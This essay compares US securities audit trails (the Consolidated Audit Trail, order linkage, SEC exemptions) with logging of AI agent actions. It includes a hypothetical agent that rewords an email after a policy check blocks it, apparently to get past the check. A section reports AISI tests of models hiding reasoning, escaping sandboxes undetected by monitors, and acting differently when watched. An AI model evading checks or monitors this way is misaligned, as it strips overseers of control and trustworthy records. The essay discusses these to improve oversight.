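# Logging the Actions of AI Agents: Lessons from Financial Market Audit Trails

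## Market audit trails and AI agent logs: what they are

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider check afterwards who did what, and when. In US securities markets, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the only one that covers individual orders across all stock and options exchanges. It is a database of order events, the reportable steps in the life of an order: its origination, its routing from one firm to another, its receipt there, and any change, cancellation, or execution (the trade itself). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, called for the database in Rule 613, which it adopted in 2012. Brokers and exchanges submit the reports, and staff at the SEC and the self-regulatory organizations use them to investigate manipulation and reconstruct disturbances. The self-regulatory organizations, which must police their own members under SEC oversight,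 are the exchanges and one association, FINRA, whose members are brokers.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or instructing other agents. A tool call is a request by the agent to outside software, such as to send an email or change a file. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent into use, and it is often not the company that developed the underlying model. An action log is the stored record of what the agent did, with inputs, results and times. A trace is the linked set of log entries for one task. After an accident, investigators use these records to reconstruct what happened, as a market regulator uses the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

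Stock orders and agent tasks both pass through several organizations, and each organization usually records only its own part.

### The path of one stock order

Suppose a customer asks her broker, Firm A, to buy 300 shares at no more than $20 each. Firm A has no direct connection to an exchange, so it passes the order to a larger broker, Firm B. Firm B splits the order, sending 100 shares to Exchange X and 200 to Exchange Y. Someone on X is selling at $20, so the 100 shares trade immediately. Nobody on Y is selling at that price, so the order for 200 waits. A few minutes later the customer cancels the rest, and her cancellation goes from A to B to Y.

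That is about a dozen order events at four organizations. Firm A knows the customer, and Firm B tells it about the 100 shares, but it has no record of how long B held the order or why B split it. Firm B knows the order came from Firm A but may never learn who the customer was. Exchange X has a 100-share order from Firm B and can't tell that it was once part of a larger one. Exchange Y has a record only of an order that arrived and was later removed.

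Suppose an investigator suspects that the 200-share order on Y was spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge the demand for a stock, and profits from their reaction. To tell spoofing from a change of mind, the investigator needs the customer's identity from A, the split from B and the events from both exchanges, all on one timeline. She also needs to know what else the customer was doing through other brokers. Joining the separately reported events of one order into a single history is called lifecycle linkage, and it is the CAT's main addition to the records that firms already kept.

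### The path of one agent task

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent task of about the same size. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have.

Such a task runs as a loop. The language model receives the instruction and a list of available tools, then produces a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model produces the next request. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Typically, the model runs on its developer's servers, the deployer or a software vendor holds the customer records, a third company receives the outside query, and an email provider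 sends the message. The model developer may hold the model's input and output text. The queried service has a request from the deployer's account. The email provider has a message from an employee's address, and its record need not show that an agent wrote it.

Longer chains make this worse. Nian and colleagues trace responsibility from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged set of instructions or code that the agent loads), to a tool and finally to an outside service. In one of their examples, Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside interface and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B picked the skill while running. Exchange X was in much the same position with its 100-share order.

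Nian and colleagues add a complication to the email case that has no close counterpart in the stock order. The agent first tried to send a different email, but a policy check blocked it. The agent then changed the text, tried again and got a human's approval. If the log includes only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the first attempt went through or the agent got around the policy by retrying. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools often omit or poorly represent errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. They write that in most deployed systems, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

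### From blue sheets to the CAT

US market regulators were once in a similar position and took decades to get out of it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that for several decades brokers answered regulators' questions about trading on printed questionnaires, called "blue sheets" for their color. As trading volume rose in the late 1980s, the SEC and the self-regulatory organizations replaced the paper forms with a standard electronic format. Regulators still use these electronic blue sheets.

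The next two systems came out of enforcement cases. In 1996, a settlement required the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed stocks. OATS was later extended to over-the-counter shares and all exchange-listed stocks. In 2000, another settlement required a group of options exchanges to build an equivalent for options, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS). Regulators also had price and quote feeds, and daily reports from the clearing agencies, which settle trades.

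| Record | What it held | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Paper blue sheets | A broker's written answers to a regulator's questions | Anything the regulator had not thought to ask that broker |
| Electronic blue sheets (late 1980s) | Executed trades, with account and customer details, on request | Orders, quotes, routes, changes and cancellations |
| OATS (ordered 1996) | Orders and trades in stocks | Options, and a complete picture across exchanges |
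| COATS (ordered 2000) | Orders, quotes and trades on options exchanges | The stock side of a strategy that used both |
| Clearing reports | Daily totals and end-of-day positions | Individual orders, or the sequence of events within a day |
| Market data feeds | Quotes and trades | The path of an order from customer to exchange |

Electronic blue sheets record only executed trades, and their detail makes this gap the easiest to underrate. For a customer's trade, the SEC's 2001 rule requires the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and even employer. But a spoofer's bait orders never trade, so they leave no entry. For the order above, a perfect set of blue sheets would show only that 100 shares were bought on Exchange X.

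Even after FINRA enriched OATS with data from other exchanges, the SEC still found it slow and error-prone to assemble a cross-market picture. In an April 2016 release, some months before it approved the plan for the CAT, the SEC explained that two data sets can only be joined if they share what it called "key fields", such as a common order number. Where these fields were missing or too coarse, staff had to match records by hand, and they could not match some records at all. Even accurate data sets could have this problem, because they had been developed separately and for different purposes.

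In 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to design a single system together, the CAT. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, and the organizations reported on July 15, 2024 that the CAT was fully in place. Since an amendment of January 2026, the CAT need not collect customers' names and other account details, so a regulator who wants a name must still ask the broker, often through the electronic blue sheets. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC proposed on November 20, 2026 to rescind Rule 613 and run the system itself. It would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

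### Registered members, standard messages, one regulator

Three features of securities markets made the CAT possible, and AI agents mostly lack all of them.

Only registered members can trade directly on an exchange, and everyone else has to trade through a member. The SEC could therefore write a single rule for the exchanges and FINRA, which in turn wrote reporting rules for their members. A broker that refuses to report risks losing its access to the market. Running an AI agent requires no such membership. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes creating registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents, which suggests that little of this kind exists yet. Existing measures are largely voluntary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizational boundaries, treats a log of the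 full chain of execution and a lasting identifier for each agent instance as foundational controls. It also notes that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, makes the logging mandatory. The standard binds only the companies that choose to adopt it, which probably excludes careless deployers.

Market messages are also largely standard. An order to buy or sell a stock has a security, a side, a quantity, usually a price, and a short list of things that can happen to it. The CAT's technical specifications fix how firms must report each of these. A tool call can contain a search phrase, a payment, forty lines of code or a paragraph of an email, and its meaning depends on the tool. The difference is partly historical, because the older market sources did not fit together until regulators imposed common fields on them. This suggests that agent developers could probably standardize how they record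 the time, the caller, the tool and whether the call succeeded. The contents would be harder to standardize, and they are often what went wrong in an agent incident.

Finally, a single regulator, the SEC, oversees both stocks and listed options, which is why it could order one database for the two. The CAT leaves out futures, which a separate agency regulates. For AI agents, regulatory authority depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that handles both patient messages and supplier invoices may fall under different regulators for each task, or under none that has a position on logs.

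According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on large language models, US brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that allows staff to recreate the original. But those rules cover the firm's books, not an agent's internal trace. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems and storage of the logs for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Neither set of rules makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved, the changes to its memory or its written reasoning as records. The answer is unlikely to be any clearer for agents outside regulated finance, such as one that books travel.

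### Published comparisons of agents and trading algorithms

Several writers have compared AI agents with algorithmic trading, in which software places orders without a human deciding on each one. They disagree about how similar the two are.

*The Blueprint Already Exists*, a newsletter essay by ssavitt, makes the boldest claim, that the accountability problems in markets and AI agents have the same structure. In both, an automated system decides on someone's behalf, and that person must later prove that the decision was proper. The essay matches four market mechanisms with four for agents. A broker's duty to document how it sought the best price corresponds to a record of what the agent saw, its instructions and its alternatives. The record-keeping rule for brokers corresponds to unalterable storage of each decision. The clearing house corresponds to a gate that blocks any action without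 a prior human authorization on file, and market surveillance to monitoring for unusual behavior.

The first pairing is the most useful because it emphasizes the information the agent had at the time, not just the result. The others are weaker. A clearing house steps in after two parties have agreed a trade, so it is an odd model for a gate that comes before the action. SEC Rule 15c3-5 is a closer match, since it requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The essay also calls for records good enough to rerun a decision and check for the same output, which is hard when a language model can answer the same input differently. The survey's view that it is unsettled whether the broker record rule covers agents' decision pathways looks safer than the essay's claim that FINRA's 2026 oversight report already brought them under it. The phrases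 that ssavitt quotes, such as "how to track agent actions and decisions", sound more like matters for firms to work out. The essay makes a commercial case for a company selling such gates, which may partly explain its confident claims.

A second newsletter essay, by meelod in *Useful Is Not Governable*, starts from Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 after a botched software deployment. Automated emails had flagged an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. The essay argues from this that information is not control, but it also describes the limits of the analogy. Trading algorithms work in a bounded environment, while an agent may write code, search documents and contact people. An algorithm's outputs are easy to read (did it buy, how much, at what price?), while an agent can use every tool correctly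 in pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent approved in March may also behave differently in June because a vendor has updated the model or someone has added a tool. The essay concludes that finance offers AI governance questions rather than a template, which seems about right. Although the essay does not say so, such updates also make a record of actions hard to interpret without a record of which model and tools were in place.

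Academic work mostly attributes the difference between trading algorithms and AI agents to autonomy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) holds that trading algorithms rigidly carry out strategies that people programmed beforehand, so any pattern among them results from human design. It therefore describes an exchange full of algorithms as a society of trading firms, not of agents. Goldstein (2026), in remarks for a European Central Bank forum, also identifies the capacity to act autonomously as what separates AI from earlier technologies in finance. If they are right, this suggests why a market audit trail can work without recording reasons. Regulators who want to know why an algorithm sent an order can ask the firm for the program. An AI agent decides much of what it will do during the task, so unless someone records its inputs at the time, regulators may have nothing to request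 later.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) expects most institutions to settle for "bounded autonomy", with agents that combine signals, prepare orders and analyze trades afterwards but do not trade on a large scale by themselves. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) foresees "high-frequency negotiation" between agents, faster than people can react, and treats high-frequency trading as a precedent. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that TradingAgents, an academic system built on language models, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

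That paper's main comparison concerns safeguards. Conventional algorithmic traders must have preset limits and, in the EU, a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. The academic trading agents in the survey often discuss risk but rarely enforce a limit on it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) is more positive about what trading firms have learned, and says that those with transparent internal oversight suffer fewer flash crashes. It supports this claim with a proposal for stricter oversight of the largest high-frequency traders, which is not evidence that oversight worked.

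*AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives the most concrete advice on records, recommending that firms store, protect and control access to agent traces under the same policies as their books. That is sensible for one firm, as are most of the mechanisms in the two newsletter essays, neither of which discusses the CAT. The 300-share order and the misdirected email pose a harder problem because no one firm holds the whole record of either.

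## Which events and settings are recorded

A regulator can join the records of Firm A, Firm B and the two exchanges only if all four record the same facts about each step. Rule 613, as printed in the Federal Register (2012), requires the record of every order event to include at least the order's code, the date, the time and the details below.

| Order event | Further details the firm must report |
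|---|---|
| Origination, or first receipt from a customer | Codes for the customer and the broker; the material terms |
| Routing | Codes for sender and destination; the desk or department, if the order stays inside the firm; the material terms |
| Receipt | Codes for receiver and sender; the material terms |
| Modification or cancellation | Who gave the instruction; for a modification, the new price, remaining size and any other changed terms |
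| Execution | Price and size; the exchange or broker that executed the order; whether the firm traded for itself or for a customer; whether the trade went into the public trade reports |

Firms must record these details as the event happens. They learn a few facts later, such as which accounts receive the shares and which firm clears the trade, and report those by 8 a.m. on the trading day after they learn them.

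Under Rule 613, the material terms of an order include the security, the price, the size (both the part other traders can see and any hidden part), whether the order is to buy or sell, the order type, how long it stays valid and, for a sale, whether it is a short sale. They also include "any special handling instructions" and, for options, a few more terms such as the strike price and expiration date. For the 300-share order, the terms would be to buy 300 shares at a limit of $20, good until the end of the day.

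The rule's lists of events and material terms are explicitly not exhaustive, and its definition of an order includes "any bid or offer". Another SEC rule defines a bid or offer as a price at which a member tells a broker or customer it is willing to trade, unless it is only a non-binding "indication of interest". Read literally, these definitions make a binding price an order even if a trader shouts it across a room or types it into a chat. Brokers and exchanges have resisted that reading, and they have also fought the SEC over two other kinds of information.

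### Quotes that people speak or type

Five US options exchanges and one stock exchange still have trading floors. A floor broker there enters a customer's order into an electronic system, then announces it aloud. Market makers, who stand ready to buy or sell, call out prices in reply, and the broker submits any resulting trade electronically. The CAT receives the electronic order and the trade. If a market maker offers 500 contracts and the broker takes 100, the database records only the 100. It leaves out any market maker whose price the broker turned down.

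Since 2020, the SEC has used temporary exemptions to let firms leave out these spoken quotes and the binding prices that brokers give by telephone, chat or text message. In August 2024 the exchanges and FINRA asked to make the exclusion permanent. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2025) sets out their case. They argued that no software could reliably pick quotes out of speech, so a person would have to listen to every conversation, live or on tape, and decide whether a quote was binding and when the trader gave it. They put the cost for the floors alone at $64 million to $113 million a year, plus $20 million to $30 million to make room for the extra staff. An industry estimate for all the exempt communications was more than $4.4 billion a year. They said regulators would gain little because the orders and trades were already in the CAT. They also said firms might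 switch to non-binding indications of interest to avoid the reporting, and customers could get worse prices.

The SEC rejected most of this for the floors. Spoken quotes would help regulators check whether brokers got their customers the best price, whether market makers honored their quotes and whether traders followed the exchange's rules on who trades first. The floors also matter because their trades are large. In the last quarter of 2024, they accounted for 0.24% of options trades but 41.6% of options trading by notional value (the value of the underlying securities).

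The SEC also thought the cost estimate was too high because it assumed a full-time employee for every floor broker and market maker. A floor broker's order is already in an electronic system, so the broker would mainly need to add the time he announced it, and one exchange, Cboe, already requires this. Exchange rules also specify when a spoken price is binding. The SEC therefore refused a permanent exclusion and gave the industry until July 31, 2030 to find a cheap way to report.

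The SEC permanently excluded telephone and chat quotes, although it considered the $4.4 billion cost estimate inflated. The estimate assumed a full-time employee on a salary of $522,651 for every trader who uses such quotes. But away from the exchange floors, no rule requires a broker to enter an order before discussing it. A negotiation can run over several days, by phone and chat, in more than one language, and it is often unclear whether a price is binding. The SEC also agreed that a reporting duty could push traders toward vaguer language, which would make the data less useful.

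I find the SEC's distinction persuasive, although it gave no figure for the benefits on either side.

The industry's evidence that no AI system could listen to and record floor quotes comes from a December 2022 letter, which is old for a claim about AI. In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked again whether to exclude floor quotes permanently, and whether AI could now capture them without a new employee for each trader.

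### Replies to requests for quotes

An investor who wants to trade a large amount can send several dealers an electronic request for quotes. The investor can accept some of the replies immediately, and firms already report those to the CAT. Other replies, which the SEC describes as not "immediately actionable", require the dealer to take a further step before a trade can happen.

Some firms deny that Rule 613 covers these replies, and the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warned that reporting them would involve costly manual work. In May 2024 the SEC exempted the replies until July 2026, on condition that the exchanges and FINRA produced a plan for reporting them. On January 23, 2026 the SEC dropped both the condition and the end date. Its *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2026) gives two main reasons: senders and receivers would both have to work out how to report information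 that their systems do not hold in a suitable form, and regulators would still see any later order that led to a trade.

The second reason is only partly convincing. If four dealers reply and the investor trades with one, the CAT has the winning price but may lack the other three, which a regulator would need to judge whether the investor got a good deal. If a dealer quotes a price and then declines to trade at it, the CAT may have no entry. The SEC's order gives no cost figure and does not estimate how many replies it covers, so an outsider cannot easily check the SEC's conclusion that the value does not justify the cost.

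### Settings fixed in the connection

Brokers send orders to an exchange, or to another broker, through electronic connections called ports. The receiver can apply settings to everything that arrives through a given port. For example, one setting stops an exchange from routing orders elsewhere, and another prevents a firm from trading with itself. The receiver can therefore treat two identical order messages differently if they arrive through different ports.

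The SEC says such a setting can be a special handling instruction, which makes it a material term that both sender and receiver must report. The Financial Information Forum asked for relief in October 2025, pointing out that receivers already report the settings, so the CAT has all the data. Senders do not have the settings in their own books, and if they reported them anyway, investigators could no longer tell which terms a sender had put in its order and which the receiver had added. Firms across the industry would also have to exchange and translate settings every day to make the two reports agree.

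The SEC granted the relief on January 23, 2026, in a second *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2026). It still saw some value in a report from the sender. If a broker wrongly believed that its port applied a price-sliding instruction, which adjusts an order's price under certain conditions, comparing its report with the exchange's would reveal the mistake. But firms do not manage port settings order by order, and a broker may change one through a website, by email or in conversation. The SEC decided that the benefit of the sender's report was too small to justify the cost, though receivers must still report the settings.

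This is the best supported of the three decisions, because the party that applies the setting still reports it. The database loses only the sender's understanding of what the setting was. An earlier exemption, from November 2023, covered six settings on exchange ports, with the useful condition that exchanges had to report the settings with each order, whether or not they affected it.

What the CAT records could change again. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Firms would then report substantially the same data directly to the agency, according to Legis1, and the public can comment on the proposal until January 25, 2027. The three exclusions are all exceptions to the existing rule or plan, so the SEC would presumably have to carry them over or argue for them again.

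### What an entry for an agent needs

No rule specifies in comparable detail what an agent's action log must contain. The misdirected email gives a fair idea of what an investigator would want it to include.

| Field | In the email case | Where the information usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's instruction | The deployer's software |
| Tool name and parameters | The email tool, with recipient, subject and text | The tool call |
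| Result | A refusal for the first draft, a confirmation for the second | The reply from the tool or policy check |
| Approval | Who approved the second draft, when, and what they saw | The deployer's approval system |
| Model version | The exact release that wrote the drafts | The model developer, and sometimes the deployer |
| System prompt | The deployer's standing instructions to the model | The deployer's configuration |
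| Permissions | Which records the agent could read, and whom it could email | Access settings at the deployer and the tool provider |

The request, tool call, result and approval each happen at a particular moment. The model version, system prompt and permissions are in place before the task starts and affect everything the agent does. This makes them similar to port-level settings, although the comparison is an inference and does not come from the SEC or the AI literature. The call that sent the email would look the same whether the system prompt told the agent to protect customer data or to finish every task as fast as possible.

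The resemblance is imperfect. A deployer's software usually sends the system prompt to the model with each request, so a full copy of the model's input would include it. But the tool call does not include it, so the email provider would have no record of it. A log entry can have its model version field filled in and still not identify the model that acted, because a request may name only a general product, and the developer can later put a newer release behind the same name. A successful call shows that the agent had the permission it used, but not which others it had.

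The port-level decision suggests that whoever controls a setting should record it. The deployer would record the system prompt, the developer the exact model version, and the tool provider the access rights on its side. Requiring every tool provider to record the deployer's system prompt as well would be much harder, and deployers would object to handing over confidential instructions.

Within one organization, recording settings should add little overhead, because a deployer can store each version once and put a short reference to it in every log entry. The log should also follow the 2023 condition by including permissions that the agent never used, because an investigator may need to know what else the agent could have done.

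The other two disputes apply less directly to agents. Telephone quotes are expensive to report because someone must turn speech into data, while most of what agents exchange is already text. It would still be hard to decide when words are binding. If one agent writes to another that it "can probably do $400", a log can record the sentence, but people could still disagree about whether it was an offer.

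The exemption for replies to requests for quotes would be a poor model for agent logs. The SEC could accept the gap partly because a later trade creates its own record. The blocked draft in the email case creates no such record, so logs should have separate entries for blocked and abandoned tool calls, even if they don't include every idea the agent considered.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for naming the fields in records of agent actions, such as the model and the tool. In the 2025 versions, recording the text of prompts, including the system prompt, was optional. That protects privacy, but a log can follow the conventions and still lack the instructions the agent was acting on.

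The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more general. It came out of a meeting on AI safety research in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability, traceable identity, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and human oversight. An outsider could hardly check whether a deployer had followed the last two without a record of permissions and approvals. The principles therefore imply recording more than tool calls, but a developer would still need a specification of which fields to record. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the practices behind the principles vary considerably in maturity, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

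### Intent in order records

Rule 613 has no field for why someone placed or canceled an order, so investigators have to infer spoofing from repeated patterns. Suppose a trader places a large order to buy on Exchange Y, sells a small number of shares on Exchange X a few seconds later at a slightly better price, and then cancels the large order. Order data alone would rarely prove that a single such sequence was spoofing. If the trader does this eighty times in a week and the large order hardly ever trades, innocent explanations become difficult to believe.

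Investigators of agent incidents may have only one instance of the behavior to study. They can look for similar behavior in the agent's other tasks, but the prompt, tools and model may have changed between tasks. However, many models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they act, and order records have no equivalent. In the email case, that text might show why the agent reworded its first draft after the policy check blocked it.

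### How far to trust reasoning text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning text offers a unique opportunity because overseers can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehavior and may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their development decisions affect it.

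The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested several of the conditions on which the method depends. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is typically another AI model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May 2026 the institute published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, about how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

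Researchers tested how well AI models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. They rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. A short or empty reasoning field is therefore no longer good evidence that a model did little thinking, at least in mathematics. The test does not show that models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

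A second test was closer to measuring faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects what actually drives the model. The researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning while they worked. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do so unprompted. For an investigator, it is more important to know how often an ordinary log omits the real reason for an action.

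A third test shows how much a monitor can miss when it checks models' actions but not their reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while such a monitor watched them. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it did not name, reached 32%.

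The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex steps. Monitoring in real time is also harder than investigating afterwards, because an investigator already knows that something went wrong and can spend weeks on the log. Still, the result is a reason not to log actions alone.

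Adding the reasoning text does not fully solve this. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Spoofing is the market equivalent, since a single dishonest order cancellation looks just like an honest one. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, so text from a test may be a poor guide to behavior in use. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize.

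Reasoning text is still worth keeping, though its strength as evidence varies, and it should be stored separately from the fields that record what the agent did. If the agent wrote after the first refusal that it would reword the email to get past the policy check, the investigator has a strong lead. If it wrote only that it would improve the tone, she should compare the two drafts to see whether the second still contained the sensitive information.

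## Linking the steps of one order or one task

Even if Firm A, Firm B and the two exchanges each record every required fact, a regulator still has four separate sets of entries and can join them only through the key fields they share.

### The daisy chain

The exchanges and FINRA chose a method called a daisy chain. Each firm gives an order its own number, in whatever form its systems use. When the firm sends the order on, it attaches another number, the routed order ID, which both sender and receiver report to the CAT. The central processor, a FINRA subsidiary, matches the reports pair by pair. It then assigns a single CAT-Order-ID to every event in the chain, as the SEC explains in its concept release. Firms don't pass the CAT-Order-ID to each other or need it to report.

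Unrelated firms can easily pick the same routed order ID, so the ID alone would not be enough to link two reports. Under the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), the reporting manual for brokers, reports from two brokers match only if they have the same date, sender, receiver, security and routed order ID. For an order sent to an exchange, the reports must also have the same session, the name of the electronic connection that carried the order. The method does not use timestamps, so a slightly wrong clock normally does not break the chain.

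With invented identifiers, the 300-share order would look like this:

| Reporter | Event | Own order ID | Routed order ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Receives the customer's order for 300 shares | A-71 | none |
| Firm A | Routes it to Firm B | A-71 | R-500 |
| Firm B | Accepts it from Firm A | B-12 | R-500 |
| Firm B | Routes 100 shares to Exchange X | B-12 | R-801 |
| Exchange X | Accepts 100 shares, which trade | X-33 | R-801 |
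| Firm B | Routes 200 shares to Exchange Y | B-12 | R-802 |
| Exchange Y | Accepts 200 shares, later cancels them | Y-90 | R-802 |

A-71 links Firm A's two events, and R-500 links Firm A to Firm B. B-12 links Firm B's three events, while R-801 links Firm B to one exchange and R-802 links it to the other. The processor gives all seven rows the same CAT-Order-ID, say C-9001. An investigator who starts with the cancellation on Exchange Y can then trace the order back to the customer's account at Firm A, even though Exchange Y's own records don't mention Firm A.

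### One mistyped field

Suppose Firm B sends an order to Exchange Y with the number R-802, but its reporting software writes R-820. Exchange Y reports R-802, the number it received, so the processor can't match the two reports. The customer's chain now ends with Firm B sending an order for 200 shares to Exchange Y, without the exchange's record of what happened next. The exchange's records show a 200-share order arriving from Firm B and later disappearing, but don't link it to a customer. Anyone looking for spoofing on that exchange would have to find the customer by comparing times, stocks and sizes by hand.

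The processor soon detects the mistake because it checks each report for a match. It sends Firm B one error notice for its own unmatched report and another because Exchange Y's unmatched report names Firm B as the sender. Exchange Y gets two equivalent notices. The notices include the combination of fields that the processor tried to match, so Firm B can see R-820 in one and R-802 in the other. It then submits a repaired record.

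A duplicate can do more damage than a typo, because if two orders have the same combination of fields, the processor links neither of them. Even a careful firm can create duplicates, since common messaging protocols require order numbers to be unique only within one session, and the match between two brokers does not include the session. A broker that opens a second connection to the same partner can therefore reuse an order number without breaking any messaging rule, and lose both links.

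Matching the six fields takes care because exchanges don't all treat them alike. Some exchange systems strip spaces or special characters from order numbers. The CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026) is a separate guide to filling in each field for each exchange. New versions have come out when an exchange opened, changed its name or moved to a new trading platform. Version 2.18 added the Texas Stock Exchange in May 2026.

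The chain also ends by design in some places. If a US broker sends an order to a foreign broker that does not report to the CAT, the processor does not look for a link beyond that point.

### Six trading days to a finished record

The deadlines count trading days after the trade, in Eastern Time. For orders on Monday, June 1, 2026, they would be:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 2, 8 a.m. | Firms and exchanges report Monday's events |
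| Tuesday, June 2, noon | The processor returns errors from its first checks |
| Wednesday, June 3, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Thursday, June 4, 8 a.m. | Firms' corrections are due |
| Tuesday, June 9, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

Firms can still send corrections after Thursday, but they count as late. Until 8 a.m. on Friday, a corrected record replaces the original. After that, the processor adds the correction to the audit trail and keeps the original.

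Before September 2025, the deadlines were earlier, with a first set of links due at 9 p.m. on the day after the trade and the final set on the fifth day, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The SEC relaxed those deadlines to save money, and in March 2026 it approved a cost-cutting amendment to the plan.

The exchanges and FINRA have asked for comments on a cheaper version but have not formally proposed it. The processor would report linking errors only twice, on the second and third mornings after the trade. A firm that sent a correction later would get credit for it but would not learn whether it had worked. Brokers objected to having so little time. The change could also make the data worse, because a firm that replaces R-820 with another wrong number might not find out.

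### Why reporting is not in real time

In 2010, the SEC proposed that firms report most order events in real time. It estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to set up and $2.1 billion a year to run. Firms objected to the expense, since many already sent OATS reports the next morning and would have needed new systems to send them within seconds. They also argued that rushed data would contain more errors. The SEC's 2012 rule set the deadline at 8 a.m. on the next trading day because the agency had decided that the added value of real-time data did not justify the cost.

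Accepting overnight reports instead of requiring them in real time was probably the right decision for linking. A chain is incomplete until the last firm has reported, and faster reporting doesn't shorten the time it takes to correct a typo. Real-time data would mainly help a regulator intervene during a disturbance. In US markets that job falls largely to brokers, which must block orders that exceed their limits, and to exchanges, which can halt trading.

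The same division of labor would suit AI agents, although this is an inference from the market case. A deployer needs its own log immediately to stop an agent mid-task. A combined record from several companies can arrive days later, as long as no company deletes its part before then.

### Orders that combine several customers

The daisy chain assumes that each order comes from one earlier order, but brokers often combine several orders into one. Suppose three customers of Firm C want to buy 400, 300 and 300 shares of the same stock. Firm C may send a single order for 1,000 shares from its own account and divide the shares afterwards. In the CAT, the 1,000-share order is called a representative order. Regulators need to know which customers it represents, for example to check whether Firm C gave the cheapest shares to a favored client.

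If Firm C's systems are connected, it reports the three customers' order numbers with the representative order. When the customers receive their shares, it reports which representative order the shares came from. However, many firms keep customer orders in an order management system and send orders to the market from a separate execution management system. If the two systems share no key, Firm C has no list of customer orders to report. Under a temporary exemption, it can mark the 1,000-share order as one that may fill customer orders and leave the list blank. When it fills a customer's order, it reports only the account the shares came from. If that account sent forty orders in the same stock that day, a regulator can't tell which of them served which customer.

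The SEC first granted this exemption in December 2020, to last until July 2023, and has since moved the end date five times. The latest extension, the *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026), runs until January 31, 2028. The Financial Information Forum had warned that without an exemption, firms would have to send the CAT large numbers of reports that it would reject and nobody could repair, give up common ways of trading, or not report those events at all. The SEC replied that it needed more time to find a solution and was open to alternatives.

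An industry group has an interest in making a duty sound impossible, and five years of extensions have given firms little reason to connect their systems. But even perfect software would leave part of the problem unsolved. A firm may guarantee a customer a price and then buy shares on its own account to cover itself, without knowing whether those shares will ever go to that customer. There may then be no single correct link to report.

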